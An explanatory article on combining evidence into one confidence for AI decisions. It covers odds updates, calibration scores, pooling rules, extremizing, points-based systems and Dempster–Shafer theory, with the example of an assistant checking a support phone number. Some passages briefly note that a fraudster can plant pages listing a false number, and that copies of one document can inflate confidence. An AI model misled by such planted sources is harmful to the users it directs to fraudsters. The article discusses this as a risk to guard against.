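# Combining several sources of evidence into one confidence for AI decisions, when some of the evidence may be fabricated

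## What does it mean to combine sources into one confidence?

Evidence combination is the branch of statistics and artificial intelligence that turns reports from several sources into a single probability that a claim is true. A source can be a web page, a sensor, a person, a database or another model. Each source reports on the claim with either a yes or no or a probability. Medical expert systems did this calculation in the 1970s. The same problem arises today when a language model answers from search results, even if nobody has specified a formula for combining them.

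Suppose a customer asks an AI assistant for a manufacturer's support line, and the assistant must decide whether a candidate telephone number is genuine. It finds a web page that lists the number as the support line. Such a page lists the number with probability 0.95 if it is genuine. If it is not, the probability is 0.02, because a page can still list a wrong number through a typo, an old directory or a mix-up with a reseller. How confident should the assistant be that the number is genuine?

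### The update in odds form

That depends partly on what the assistant believed before it saw the page, which is its prior probability. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that the number is genuine once the page is in hand, and a matching expression for the probability that it isn't. Divide one by the other and the awkward term, the overall probability of seeing such a page, cancels. What remains is short:

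odds after the report = likelihood ratio × odds before the report

The odds of a claim with probability p are p/(1 − p). The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false, here 0.95/0.02 = 47.5. The assistant multiplies its even prior odds by this ratio to get odds of 47.5 to 1, a probability of 47.5/48.5, or 0.979.

The prior matters a good deal at this stage. If only one candidate number in a hundred is genuine, the same page raises the assistant's confidence from 0.01 to 0.32, and the number is still probably wrong. A page of this kind counts against the number if it leaves the number out. The likelihood ratio is then 0.05/0.98, which cuts the odds by a factor of about 20.

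If the assistant finds three such pages, all independent, their ratios multiply to 47.5 × 47.5 × 47.5, or about 107,000. Starting from even odds, the chance that the number is false is then less than one in a hundred thousand. That is surprisingly high certainty for three web pages, and nearly all the difficulty in combining evidence lies in the assumptions behind it.

Multiplication becomes addition on a logarithmic scale, as Charles Sanders Peirce noted in 1878. The log-odds of a claim with probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). Even odds are zero on this scale, each page adds ln 47.5 = 3.86, and three pages add 11.58. Multiplying a report's contribution by a factor, called a weight, adjusts how much the report counts. A page with weight 1 counts in full, and a page with weight 0 counts for nothing. A page with weight 0.5 adds 1.93, which raises the assistant's confidence from 0.5 to only 0.87.

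People often describe a source by its reliability, the probability that its report is correct, but that single figure isn't quite enough to do the update. The page in the example is right 95% of the time about genuine numbers and 98% of the time about false ones, so its likelihood ratio for a positive report is 0.95/0.02 = 47.5. A source that is right 95% of the time about both has a ratio of 0.95/0.05 = 19. The strength of a positive report depends mostly on how rarely the source gives one by mistake, which is usually the harder figure to measure. If the true rate of mistaken listings is 0.10 rather than 0.02, the ratio for one page falls fivefold, from 47.5 to 9.5, and the ratio for three pages falls 125-fold, from 107,000 to 857.

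The other assumption is independence, which doesn't have its everyday meaning here. In *Modular Belief Updates and Confusion about Measures of Certainty*, Horvitz and Heckerman (2014) explain that you can always multiply likelihood ratios if you calculate the second report's ratio with the first report already known. The assistant can skip that step and use 47.5 again only if the reports are conditionally independent. This means that, among genuine numbers, knowing that one page lists a number doesn't help you predict whether another page lists it too, and that the same is true among false numbers.

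The pages can be strongly related in every other sense. D'Agostini's *A defense of Columbo* (2010) makes this point about evidence in court. Before the assistant has seen anything, the chance that a given page lists the number is 0.485. Once it has seen one page that lists the number, the chance that the next one does rises to 0.93. This is not a violation, because both pages reflect the same fact. It would be a violation if two pages listed the same false number because both took it from the same place.

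### A probability is not a score

Many of the numbers between 0 and 1 that systems produce are not probabilities. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, separate two scales that are easy to confuse. On a probability scale, 0.5 means that the claim is as likely to be true as false, while on a support scale it means that the evidence has no bearing on the claim. For example, if one candidate number in a hundred is genuine, a page with nothing relevant on it belongs at 0.5 on the support scale and leaves the probability that a given candidate is genuine at 0.01.

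Some early expert systems failed to separate the strength of evidence from the starting probability. MYCIN, a medical system whose designers published its scoring model in 1975, attached a "certainty factor" to each rule. For evidence that favours a diagnosis, the factor was the rise in probability divided by the largest rise possible. It was supposed to describe the evidence alone, but it also depends on the starting probability. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 99 has a factor of about 0.49 when it raises a diagnosis from 0.01 to 0.50, but 0.98 when it raises one from 0.50 to 0.99. Horvitz and Heckerman found a related problem in INTERNIST-1, a system for diagnosis in internal medicine. Its builders asked doctors how strongly a finding should make them consider a disease, which is close to asking for a final probability, and then added up the answers as if each were a separate change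 in belief.

The same mistake is just as easy to make today. Suppose a second AI model tells the assistant that the number is genuine with probability 0.979. If that model started from even odds, its evidence has a likelihood ratio of 47.5. If it started from a probability of 0.9, the ratio is only about 5.3, and the rest of its confidence comes from its prior. Pooling rules address which formula should merge such reports, but no formula can give the right answer unless someone has established what the reported numbers mean.

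### Checking confidence against outcomes

A single 0.979 probability that the number is genuine can't be right or wrong by itself, since the number either is genuine or isn't, but a long run of such probabilities can be. A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the claims it holds at 80% confidence are true.

Suppose three assistants each estimate the probability that each of ten telephone numbers is genuine, and five of the numbers are. The flat assistant gives every number the base rate, 0.5. The measured assistant gives 0.8 to five numbers, of which four are genuine, and 0.2 to the other five, of which one is genuine. The overconfident assistant sorts the numbers into the same two groups but gives them 0.99 and 0.01.

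| Assistant | Expected calibration error | Brier score | Logarithmic score (bits) | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Measured | 0 | 0.16 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Overconfident | 0.19 | 0.196 | 1.34 | 0.80 |

Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence. The overconfident assistant states 0.99 for the group where 80% of the numbers are genuine and 0.01 for the group where 20% are, so the gap is 0.19 in both. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, and lower is better. In the measured assistant's upper group, the squared difference is 0.04 for each of the four genuine numbers and 0.64 for the false one, which averages 0.16. The lower group also averages 0.16. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly picked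 genuine number gets a higher confidence than a randomly picked false one, with ties counted as half. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) use the same measure in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* under its usual name, ROC AUC.

The flat assistant is perfectly calibrated but useless. Dawid's *On Individual Risk* (2014) gives the classic example of a place where it rains every other day. A forecaster who always announces a 50% chance of rain is calibrated overall, and so is a forecaster with a crystal ball who announces only 0% or 100% and is always right. A calibration figure therefore means little unless we also know whether the system can tell true claims from false ones.

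The Brier score combines the two qualities, and Foster and Hart's *Calibeating* (2022) describes how to separate them. One part is the squared calibration error. The other, called refinement, is what would remain if someone corrected the stated probabilities without re-sorting the cases. For the overconfident assistant, the parts are 0.036 and 0.16, and correcting its probabilities would fix its only fault. The flat assistant's 0.25 is all refinement, so correcting its probabilities wouldn't lower it. Because the score combines both parts, a better Brier score doesn't by itself demonstrate better calibration, as Terven and colleagues warn.

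The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability that the system gave to what actually happened. The overconfident assistant beats the flat one on the Brier score but does much worse on the logarithmic score, because the Brier penalty for one answer can't exceed 1, while the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit. Giving a genuine number a confidence of 0.01, for example, brings a penalty of 6.6 bits. Tammet and colleagues explain the score in terms of betting. Suppose each assistant bets all its money on each number at even odds, dividing it between "genuine" and "false" according to its stated confidence. After the ten numbers, the measured assistant has almost seven times its starting money, the flat one has what it started with, and the overconfident one has less than a tenth left.

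Both scores are proper, which means that a system gets its best expected score by stating the probability it believes. Expected calibration error lacks that property, as the flat assistant's score of zero shows. It can also change sharply when the answers barely change, as an example from Gopalan and Hu (2025), *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, shows when applied here. If an assistant says 0.5 for both a genuine number and a false one, its error is zero. If it instead says 0.501 for the genuine number and 0.499 for the false one, its answers are slightly better, but its error jumps to 0.499. In practice people sort answers into bins first, but for predictors like this one the binned error switches between zero and nearly 0.5 depending on whether the number of bins is odd or even, so a reported calibration error is hard to interpret without knowing how the answers were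 binned.

### From a confidence to a decision

The assistant still has to either give the customer the number or hold it back. Suppose giving out a false number costs the customer $990 on average, because a fraudster answers, and holding back a genuine one costs $10 in wasted time. If the number is genuine with probability p, giving it out has an expected cost of (1 − p) × $990, and holding it back has an expected cost of p × $10. Giving it out is better when p exceeds 990/(990 + 10), or 0.99. In general, the threshold is the cost of wrongly acting divided by the sum of that cost and the cost of wrongly holding back.

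With one page, the probability that the number is right is 0.979, but the assistant should still withhold it, because giving it out would cost $20.41 on average, against $9.79 for silence. A second independent page raises the odds to 2,256 to 1, a probability of 0.9996, and lowers the expected cost of giving the number out to 44 cents.

With other costs, the threshold can be very low. In Gopalan and Hu's example, carrying an umbrella on a dry day costs 0.1 and getting caught in the rain without one costs 0.9, so a 10% chance of rain is enough to justify taking it. They also prove that if a forecast is calibrated, a person with no other information can do no better than to treat it as the true probability, whatever their costs. Höltgen (2026) adds in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* that, to predict the total cost of many decisions, the probabilities should be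 calibrated within each group of cases that carry the same stakes. An assistant that is too sure about bank numbers and too unsure about pizza shops may look well calibrated on average and still lose its users a lot of money.

The same logic applies to abstention, declining to answer or act because confidence is too low. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes telling a language model to answer only if its confidence is above t, with one point for a correct answer, zero for "I don't know" and a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. At t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points. At the assistant's threshold of 0.99 it would be 99 points, and 99 to 1 is the same ratio as $990 to $10.

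How well a threshold works depends on how accurate the probability it is applied to is. Terven and colleagues trained a separate component to decide which answers the language model Qwen3-14B should release, and compared it with a filter based on the model's own calibrated confidence. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, the component answered 30.9% of questions and the filter 20.2%, averaged over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. Of the answers released, 14.5% were wrong with the component and 23.0% with the filter. They then applied the same component, with its calibration unchanged, to a second set of questions, NQ-Open. It scored worse there than a system that never answers, so at one or both thresholds the answers it released must have been right less often than the threshold required.

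The assistant's decision to give out the number has the same weakness, because it depended on the second page. If both pages descend from one original directory entry, they share an evidence root and the second adds nothing. The customer then faces the $20.41 risk while the assistant calculates 44 cents. Reliability also varies with context, so 0.02 may be a fair figure for established retailers and far too low for forum posts. The figure also covers only honest mistakes. A fraudster who wants customers to ring a false number can put up pages that list it. A false number may then be nearly as likely to be listed as a genuine one, which brings the likelihood ratio close to 1.

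## Which rule should combine the numbers?

Suppose the assistant asks two other models whether the telephone number is genuine, and one gives a probability of 0.3 and the other 0.8. These are finished probabilities rather than likelihood ratios, so the assistant needs a pooling rule to combine them. The common rules give results from 0.55 to 1 for this pair. Tammet and colleagues work out when each rule gives the correct answer.

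| Rule | Formula for reports p and q | Result for 0.3 and 0.8 | Correct when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average (linear pool) | (p + q)/2 | 0.55 | one of two equally likely cases applies, with one report for each case |
| Geometric pool | odds = √(odds of p × odds of q) | 0.57 | the evidence is independent, the prior is 0.5 and both sources double their log-odds |
| Multiplied odds | odds = odds of p × odds of q | 0.63 | the evidence is independent and the prior is 0.5 |
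| Maximum | the larger of p and q | 0.80 | the reports concern two events, and the likelier one happens whenever the other does |
| Noisy-or | 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q) | 0.86 | the reports concern two independent events |
| Bounded sum | p + q, but at most 1 | 1.00 | the reports concern two events that overlap as little as possible |

### Averages, products and weights

Averaging suits a question that could mean two things. Suppose the customer asked about "Acme", which could be a British firm or an unrelated American one, and the number is right with probability 0.3 for the British firm and 0.8 for the American. If the two readings are equally likely, the number is right with probability 0.55, the plain average. If the customer means the American firm with probability 0.7, that probability becomes the weighted average 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.65. The weights are the probabilities of the two readings,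 not the quality of the sources. Averaging also suits a system that answers from several retrieved passages, provided each passage's weight is the probability that it is the relevant one. Tammet and colleagues point out that a plain average over passages may not meet that condition.

Now suppose there is only one Acme, and the two models looked at independent evidence about it. Their odds are 0.43 and 4, the product is 1.71, and the combined probability is 0.63. But each model started from a prior, and multiplying the odds counts that prior twice. If both used the same prior π, the correction is to divide its odds out once:

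combined odds = odds of p × odds of q × (1 − π)/π

With n reports, the last factor appears n − 1 times. It has no effect when the prior is 0.5 but a large effect when the prior is far from 0.5. For example, if only one candidate number in a hundred is genuine, reports of 0.3 and 0.8 are both far above the prior and combine to 0.994. If nine in ten are genuine, the same reports are both below the prior and combine to 0.16.

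The geometric pool and the multiplied odds both make the combined log-odds a weighted sum of the reported log-odds. Weights of 1 multiply the odds, and weights of 1/2 give the geometric pool. A weight can also correct a source that consistently exaggerates. If a model reports odds of 16 to 1 when its evidence justifies 4 to 1, it has doubled its log-odds, and a weight of 1/2 corrects that. Tammet and colleagues simulated one model that doubled its log-odds and another that halved them. Weights of 1/2 and 2, respectively, recovered the true probabilities and scored 0.380 bits per question better than answering 0.5 every time. The best equal weights scored 0.280 bits better. The simulation treated the two distortions as known, but in practice someone has to estimate them from past answers.

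Noisy-or, the maximum and the bounded sum instead give the probability that at least one of several events happens, under different assumptions about how the events are related. Suppose the customer has two different phone numbers to try, which reach the manufacturer with probabilities 0.3 and 0.8. If they fail independently, both fail with probability 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, so at least one works with probability 0.86, which is the noisy-or. If the weaker number works only when the stronger one does, the probability is 0.8, the maximum. Without knowing how the failures are related, the assistant can say only that the probability lies between 0.8 and the bounded sum, which is 1 here.

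Using these rules on two opinions about a single claim is a mistake. If two models with independent evidence and an even prior each assign a probability of 0.3 that the number is genuine, noisy-or gives 0.51, making the number more likely genuine than not even though both estimates were well below one half. Multiplying the odds gives 0.16.

### What the wrong rule costs

Tammet and colleagues measured such mistakes by simulating reports and outcomes whose true probabilities they could calculate. They scored each rule with the logarithmic score. The table shows how many bits per question each rule lost compared with stating the true probability.

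| How the reports arose | Average | Geometric | Multiplied odds | Noisy-or |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of two readings applies | 0 | 0.002 | 0.085 | 0.310 |
| Independent evidence, even prior | 0.089 | 0.070 | 0 | 0.276 |
| The same, but both sources double their log-odds | 0.015 | 0 | 0.118 | 0.381 |
| At least one of two independent attempts succeeds | 0.214 | 0.214 | 0.269 | 0 |
| At least one of two nested attempts succeeds | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.118 | 0.087 |

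Averaging independent evidence instead of multiplying it loses 0.089 bits per bet. After 100 bets at even odds, someone who averaged would have about 1/478 of the money of someone who multiplied. But when only one of two readings applied, multiplying scored worse than answering 0.5 every time.

In the three settings where both reports concern a single claim, the geometric pool has the smallest worst-case loss of the four rules, at 0.070 bits. That makes it a reasonable fallback for an assistant that knows nothing about where its reports came from, although a different mix of reports could change the ranking. The simulations measure the loss from each mistake, but not how often real sources resemble each setting.

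A simple accuracy test would not reveal most of these differences between the rules. Tammet and colleagues prove that, for any two reports with probabilities p and q, averaging, geometric pooling and multiplying the odds all give a probability above 1/2 in exactly the same cases, when p + q > 1. For multiplied odds, this is because pq > (1 − p)(1 − q) simplifies to p + q > 1. A system that only has to choose between "genuine" and "false", where both errors are equally bad, therefore makes the same decisions under all three rules.

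The support-line assistant needs a probability of at least 0.99 before it gives out a number. If it averages two independent reports of 0.95, each based on an even prior, it gets 0.95 and withholds the number. If it multiplies their odds instead, it gets a probability of 0.997 and gives the number out. With more than two reports, the two rules can also fall on opposite sides of 1/2. For example, reports of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.01 average to 0.54, but multiplying their odds gives a probability of 0.14.

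According to Tammet and colleagues, studies of language-model confidence mainly compare voting, averaged confidence and voting weighted by confidence. These studies usually choose the rule that scores best on a benchmark, without modelling how the reports depend on one another. That rule may fail on new questions if the models' errors are related differently than they were on the benchmark.

### Why averages come out too cautious

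The average of two different calibrated reports is not itself calibrated. *Combining probability forecasts* (Ranjan and Gneiting, 2010) proves that any non-trivial weighted average of distinct calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated and also lacks sharpness, meaning it stays too close to the middle.

Suppose two independent sources judge whether numbers are genuine, and each is right 70% of the time. Half the numbers are genuine. Each source reports a probability of either 0.7 or 0.3 that a number is genuine, and each is calibrated. When both report 0.7, multiplying their odds gives (7/3)², or 5.4 to 1, so the number is genuine with probability 0.845. Averaging their reports gives only 0.7. The sources agree in 58% of cases, and whenever they do, the average is off by 0.145. The average has a Brier score of 0.193, which is better than the 0.21 of either source alone but worse than the 0.181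 from multiplying the odds.

This happens in general because averaging shrinks the reports more than it shrinks the information in them. If the outcome is coded as 1 or 0, a calibrated report's covariance with the outcome equals the report's own variance. The average of two calibrated reports has a covariance with the outcome equal to the mean of their two variances, but its own variance is smaller than that mean by a quarter of the variance of the difference between the reports. So true frequencies move further from the base rate than the averaged reports do. In the example, each source's variance is 0.04 and the average's is 0.0232, a ratio of 1.72, so when the averaged report is 0.2 from the base rate, the true frequency is 0.345 from it.

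Averaging is still correct for the ambiguous question about Acme because the theorem doesn't apply there. Each report gives a probability under only one reading of the question, so it isn't a calibrated forecast of whether the number is right for this customer.

Ranjan and Gneiting's remedy is to average first and then transform the result with the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution, which has two adjustable parameters. If both are 1, the average doesn't change. If both are 3, an average of 0.7 becomes 0.837, close to the 0.845 needed in the example, while an average of 0.5 doesn't change. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, explains that one can fit these parameters together with the averaging weights by maximum likelihood, which requires a record of past reports and outcomes. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) extends the method from yes-or-no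 events to whole distributions and notes that it can also recalibrate a single source. The plain average is still more widely used, according to *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025).

### Extremizing, and when it overshoots

Forecasters use a rougher fix for the same problem, called extremizing, which takes an average and pushes it towards 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. A common version averages the log-odds and multiplies the result by a factor greater than 1. For two reports of 0.7, the average log-odds are 0.85, and a factor of 2 gives a probability of 0.845, which is correct for two independent sources with an even prior.

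The technique did well in forecasting tournaments. Tammet and colleagues cite two 2014 studies, one led by Jonathan Baron and the other by Ville Satopää, in which it improved scores. Mellers and colleagues found in the same year that it can improve group forecasts of international events. But a factor tuned on past questions can overfit them, and it doesn't show why the adjustment was needed.

*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2016) begins its explanation with a coin example. Someone draws a coin from a basket that holds one fair coin and one with two heads. Two forecasters each see a flip come up heads, and each reports a probability of 2/3 that the coin is the two-headed one. The combined probability should stay at 2/3 if they watched the same flip, but rise to 4/5 if they watched separate flips. The reports are identical in both cases,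 so no formula that uses only the reports can be right in both.

Their model treats the evidence on a question as a pool of tiny items for and against. Each of N calibrated forecasters knows a share δ of the pool, and any two of them have a fraction λ of their shares in common. The effective number of sources is m = N/(1 + (N − 1)λ), which falls from N when nothing is shared to 1 when everything is. The best combined forecast multiplies the average report by

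m × √((1 − δ)/(1 − mδ))

on the probit scale, a relative of log-odds that uses the normal distribution. Suppose two forecasters each know 30% of the evidence and both report 0.7. The combined forecast is 0.92 if they share nothing, 0.77 if they share half of what they know, and 0.7 if they share all of it. The 0.92 is higher than the earlier 0.845 because the forecasters' information in this model is independent outright, rather than independent once the answer is known.

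So forecasts need little extremizing when they come from people who work closely together, and more when they come from a large and diverse group. Satopää and colleagues also prove that if the forecasters know unequal amounts, pushing the probit average slightly outward is more likely to help than to hurt. The proof assumes the forecasters are calibrated. If two independent models instead both double their log-odds, the geometric pool is already exact, and pushing it any further outward overshoots.

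Shared evidence is harder to correct for. If both reports rest on one observation, a factor of 2 turns a correct 0.7 into 0.845. Tammet and colleagues also simulated two sources that each had one shared observation and one of their own. The best single factor for all cases was 1.2, and it still lost 0.044 bits per question, because the right correction depends on what the shared observation was.

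### What the axioms settle

Another approach is to list the properties a good rule should have and find which rules have them. Genest and Zidek (1986) and Dietrich and List (2016) survey this literature. One natural property is that if all sources report the same probability, the combined probability should equal it. Another is that the combined probability of an answer should depend only on what the sources reported about that answer. When there are at least three possible answers, only the weighted average has both properties.

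The geometric pool fails the second demand. Suppose the assistant has three candidate numbers. One source gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. Both sources give the first candidate 0.5, but the geometric pool gives it 0.56, because the sources disagree about the other two and the rule rescales the results to sum to 1.

The geometric pool does correctly handle new evidence that reaches everyone. Suppose both models learn something with a likelihood ratio of 4. The geometric pool gives the same result whether the models update before the assistant pools their reports or the assistant pools first and then updates. With the average, the result depends on the order. Updating first raises reports of 0.3 and 0.8 to 0.63 and 0.94, which average to 0.79, while averaging first and then updating gives 0.83.

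Multiplying the odds treats private evidence correctly. If only one model learns the new fact, the combined odds rise fourfold, whereas the geometric pool with equal weights only doubles them. But if both models learn the same fact, multiplying counts it twice and raises the odds sixteenfold. Multiplying also violates the demand that unanimous reports be left unchanged, since two reports of 0.7 become 0.845.

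No rule can satisfy all of these demands, because they conflict. A rule should count each source's private evidence in full and shared evidence only once, but the coin example shows that both kinds can produce exactly the same reports. Tammet and colleagues add that the axioms describe the formulas but cannot determine which formula fits a given way of producing the reports.

### Adding up points

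Many working systems use a cruder rule than any of these, giving each source some points and acting when the total is high enough. *Split the Labor* (Wu, 2026) describes one such system, built on proprietary operational records. A language model reads each document in a case separately and proposes a reason for the case's outcome. A document that is long enough scores 1.0 if the model backs its proposal with a grounded rationale and 0.3 if the rationale is missing. Shorter documents score 0, except for one type of proposal that earns 0.3. The system reports a reason once that reason's total reaches 1.0. Its builders set the weights and threshold by hand and never fitted them to data.

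The total ignores documents that could have supported a reason but didn't. In Wu's example, all the documents are equally reliable. Each supports a reason with probability 0.9 if the reason applies and 0.2 if it doesn't, and the reason applies in one case in five. If two of three documents support the reason, the probability that it applies is 0.39. If two of six support it, the points are the same, but the probability is about 0.001.

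Each supporting document adds 1.50 to the log-odds, and each silent one subtracts 2.08. A fixed points threshold is therefore equivalent to a probability threshold that falls with every extra document, which Wu calls count-scale drift. The drift is larger with better readers, because a silent document is then stronger evidence. At rates of 0.95 and 0.05, the threshold falls by 2.94 log-odds per document.

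The same thing can happen with the support line. With the page rates used earlier, 0.95 and 0.02, and an even prior, two pages that list the number and one that leaves it out give a probability of 0.991 that it is genuine. If four pages leave it out instead of one, the probability falls to 0.015. This holds only if each page would normally list the genuine number. A page that the search never returned doesn't count as leaving it out, which is why, as Wu accepts, the drift may not appear in retrieval systems.

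Hand-set weights can also rank sets of evidence in the wrong order, and this affects retrieval systems too. Wu considers three grades of document, with support rates of 0.55 against 0.35, 0.75 against 0.25, and 0.95 against 0.05, and gives them weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 1.0. Four supporting documents of the weakest grade score 1.2 and pass the threshold, although their combined likelihood ratio is only about 6. Three of the middle grade score 0.9 and fail, although their combined likelihood ratio is 27. Moving the threshold can't fix this, because the weaker evidence would still have the higher score. Many systems add a bonus for agreement, but this doesn't help either, because with equal weights it has the same effect as changing the threshold.

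Wu proposes to fix this by returning to log-likelihood ratios. For each grade of document, the system's builders use labelled cases to estimate how often a document supports a reason that applies (α) and how often it supports one that doesn't (β). The system starts from the prior log-odds, adds ln(α/β) for each document that supports the reason and ln((1 − α)/(1 − β)) for each that doesn't, and compares the resulting probability with a threshold. Uninformative documents automatically get a weight near zero. The result is exact if the rates are right, the documents are conditionally independent and a document's grade is not itself evidence about the reason. Wu expects the last condition to fail because the model probably finds a rationale more easily when the reason applies. Wu also proposes a separate discount for documents with a common origin.

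The argument for the repair is mathematical, and nobody has yet shown that it improves this system. Wu's experiments varied how the model read the documents but always used the points rule. On 33 test cases, precision was 0.645 when the model read all the documents in one prompt and 0.772 when it read them separately, with a fallback to the most common reason. Recall fell from 0.607 to 0.554, and the average F1 score per case, which balances precision and recall, was 0.614 for both methods. Wu also predicts that the points rule should be less precise in cases with more documents, after allowing for how common each reason is. Wu hasn't tested this, although the system already stores the necessary data.

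The repair is also weak against volume, since each additional supporting document of the same grade adds the same amount to the log-odds, and enough of them can produce any level of confidence. Noisy-or gives only slight protection against this, though Wu suggests it is safer because each further document adds less confidence and volume alone can never produce certainty. If each supporting document has an even chance of being sufficient on its own, ten of them bring noisy-or to 0.999, even if all ten are copies of one document.

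## How can ignorance and conflict be represented?

An assistant may assign a probability of 0.5 to the telephone number being genuine because it found two equally strong reports, one for and one against, or because it found nothing and started from an even prior. Dempster–Shafer theory separates these cases by adding a value for how much the evidence leaves open. The statistician Arthur Dempster laid its foundations in the 1960s, and Glenn Shafer turned it into a general theory of evidence in 1976.

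*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explains the idea with a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. Only one side certainly has a star, so the evidence supports rolling a star to degree 1/6. The three hidden sides could also have stars, so a star is plausible to degree 4/6. If you had to give a single probability, you might say 1/3, the share of stars among the sides you have seen.

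### Masses and Dempster's rule

The theory starts from a list of possible answers, exactly one of which is true. A mass function divides a total of 1 among sets of these answers. The possible answers for the telephone number are "genuine" and "false", and mass can go on either one or on the set containing both, which means "don't know". Suppose a page lists the number and the assistant thinks there is a 0.8 chance that the page is trustworthy. The assistant puts 0.8 on "genuine" and 0.2 on "don't know". It puts nothing on "false", because an untrustworthy page is no evidence either way and may still be right by luck.

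The belief in a claim is the total mass on sets that guarantee it, which is 0.8 here. Its plausibility is 1 minus the belief in its opposite. That belief is 0 here, so the claim's plausibility is 1.

Now suppose a second, independent source, trustworthy with probability 0.75, reports that the number is false. Dempster's rule multiplies each mass from one source by each mass from the other and assigns the product to the answers their two sets share.

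| | Second source: false (0.75) | Second source: don't know (0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| **First source: genuine (0.8)** | conflict, 0.60 | genuine, 0.20 |
| **First source: don't know (0.2)** | false, 0.15 | don't know, 0.05 |

"Genuine" and "false" can't both be true, so the product of their masses, 0.60, is conflict. The rule discards it and divides the other masses by the remaining 0.40, a step called normalisation. That leaves 0.5 on "genuine", 0.375 on "false" and 0.125 on "don't know". Normalisation makes sense here because two sources that contradict each other can't both be trustworthy, so the assistant should consider only the cases where at least one is untrustworthy.

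If both sources had supported the number, there would be no conflict and the belief would be 1 − 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.95. This noisy-or formula works here, although it was a mistake for two opinions about one claim, because 0.8 and 0.75 are the probabilities that each source is trustworthy, and one trustworthy source is enough to establish the number. If each source divides all its belief between true and false, Dempster's rule is the same as multiplying odds with an even prior, and reports of 0.3 and 0.8 again combine to 0.63.

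### Zadeh's two doctors

Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, published the best-known objection to Dempster's rule in 1979. In his example, one doctor gives meningitis a mass of 0.99 and a brain tumour 0.01, while another gives concussion 0.99 and a tumour 0.01. The tumour is the only diagnosis both doctors support, and the product of its masses is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. *Resolving Zadehs Paradox* (2025) calculates that the other products, which all represent conflict, add up to 0.9999. The rule discards this conflict and divides the tumour's 0.0001 by the remaining 0.0001, which gives the tumour a mass of 1 even though both doctors thought it very unlikely.

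*DSmT*, which proposes a rival theory, emphasises the problem that the size of the doctors' doubts makes no difference either. If each doctor had given the tumour 0.4, or one in a million, the combined confidence in it would still be 1.

The usual fix is discounting. The assistant multiplies each of a source's masses by its trust in that source and moves the rest to "don't know". With trust of 0.9, the first doctor's masses become 0.891 for meningitis, 0.009 for a tumour and 0.1 for "don't know", and the second doctor's change likewise. Meningitis now gets a product of 0.891 × 0.1 = 0.0891, from the first doctor's mass for it and the second doctor's "don't know". Concussion gets the same product with the doctors' roles reversed. The tumour's products add up to only 0.0019, and "don't know" gets 0.01. After division by their total of 0.19, meningitis and concussion each have 0.47, the tumour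 has 0.01, and "don't know" has 0.05.

Very little doubt is enough. At a trust of 0.99 the tumour gets 0.015, and even at 0.9999 it gets only 0.34.

### The rule or the inputs?

Zadeh blamed normalisation. In *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, Zadeh and Ralescu (2013) question its validity, particularly when the sources supply ordinary probability distributions, as both doctors do.

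Philippe Smets's transferable belief model usually combines evidence with the unnormalised rule, which leaves out the division (Pichon and Denœux, 2010, *The Unnormalized Dempster's Rule of Combination*). The 0.9999 stays as mass on the empty set, which contains none of the possible answers, and Smets takes it as a sign that the true diagnosis may not be on the list. This warning is useful, but it doesn't tell a doctor how to treat the patient. For a decision, the model converts masses into probabilities that sum to 1. The tumour is the only diagnosis with any mass, so its probability is 1 again.

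Ronald Yager's rule assigns the conflicting belief to "don't know" instead. The tumour still gets 0.0001 and the other 0.9999 is uncommitted, which describes two disagreeing doctors more sensibly. But the result then depends on the order in which the sources are combined. Suppose two sources are certain that the number is genuine and a third is certain that it is false. If the assistant combines two opposing sources first, it gets complete ignorance, and the remaining source then makes it certain that the number is genuine. If it combines the two agreeing sources first, it ends up with complete ignorance.

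Other researchers defend the rule and blame the inputs. *Zadeh Example*, a guide to a statistics package, builds on a 2005 argument by R. Haenni. The first doctor never considered concussion and the second never considered meningitis, so the guide assumes only that at least one of them is right. Most of the mass, 0.9801, then goes to "meningitis or concussion", and the tumour gets a probability of about 0.01. *DSmT* objects that Haenni solved a modified example rather than the original. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* rejects the claim that discounting the evidence before combining it can fix every problem with the rule.

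A Bayesian can reply that the problem isn't specific to Dempster–Shafer theory, because multiplying the doctors' probabilities with an even prior also makes the tumour certain. Each doctor gave the other's diagnosis a probability of zero, and no evidence can raise a zero. The remedy is to model the chance that a source is wrong. Suppose each doctor's report is sound with probability 0.9 and otherwise worthless, and the assistant replaces a worthless report with equal probabilities for the three diseases. Meningitis and concussion then get 0.49 each and the tumour 0.03.

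This has nearly the same effect as discounting, except that the Bayesian has to specify what a worthless report looks like, while discounting leaves that open and keeps 0.05 of the mass uncommitted. Since a slight doubt about the doctors removes the absurd result under either theory, the inputs seem to be the main problem. The rule is also partly at fault, because its final answer doesn't show that it has discarded 99.99% of the evidence.

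### Opinions with a base rate

A mass function has no term for the prior probability of a claim. Audun Jøsang's subjective logic adds one, called the base rate. An opinion about a claim consists of belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which sum to 1, and the base rate a. The overall probability of the claim is b + a × u.

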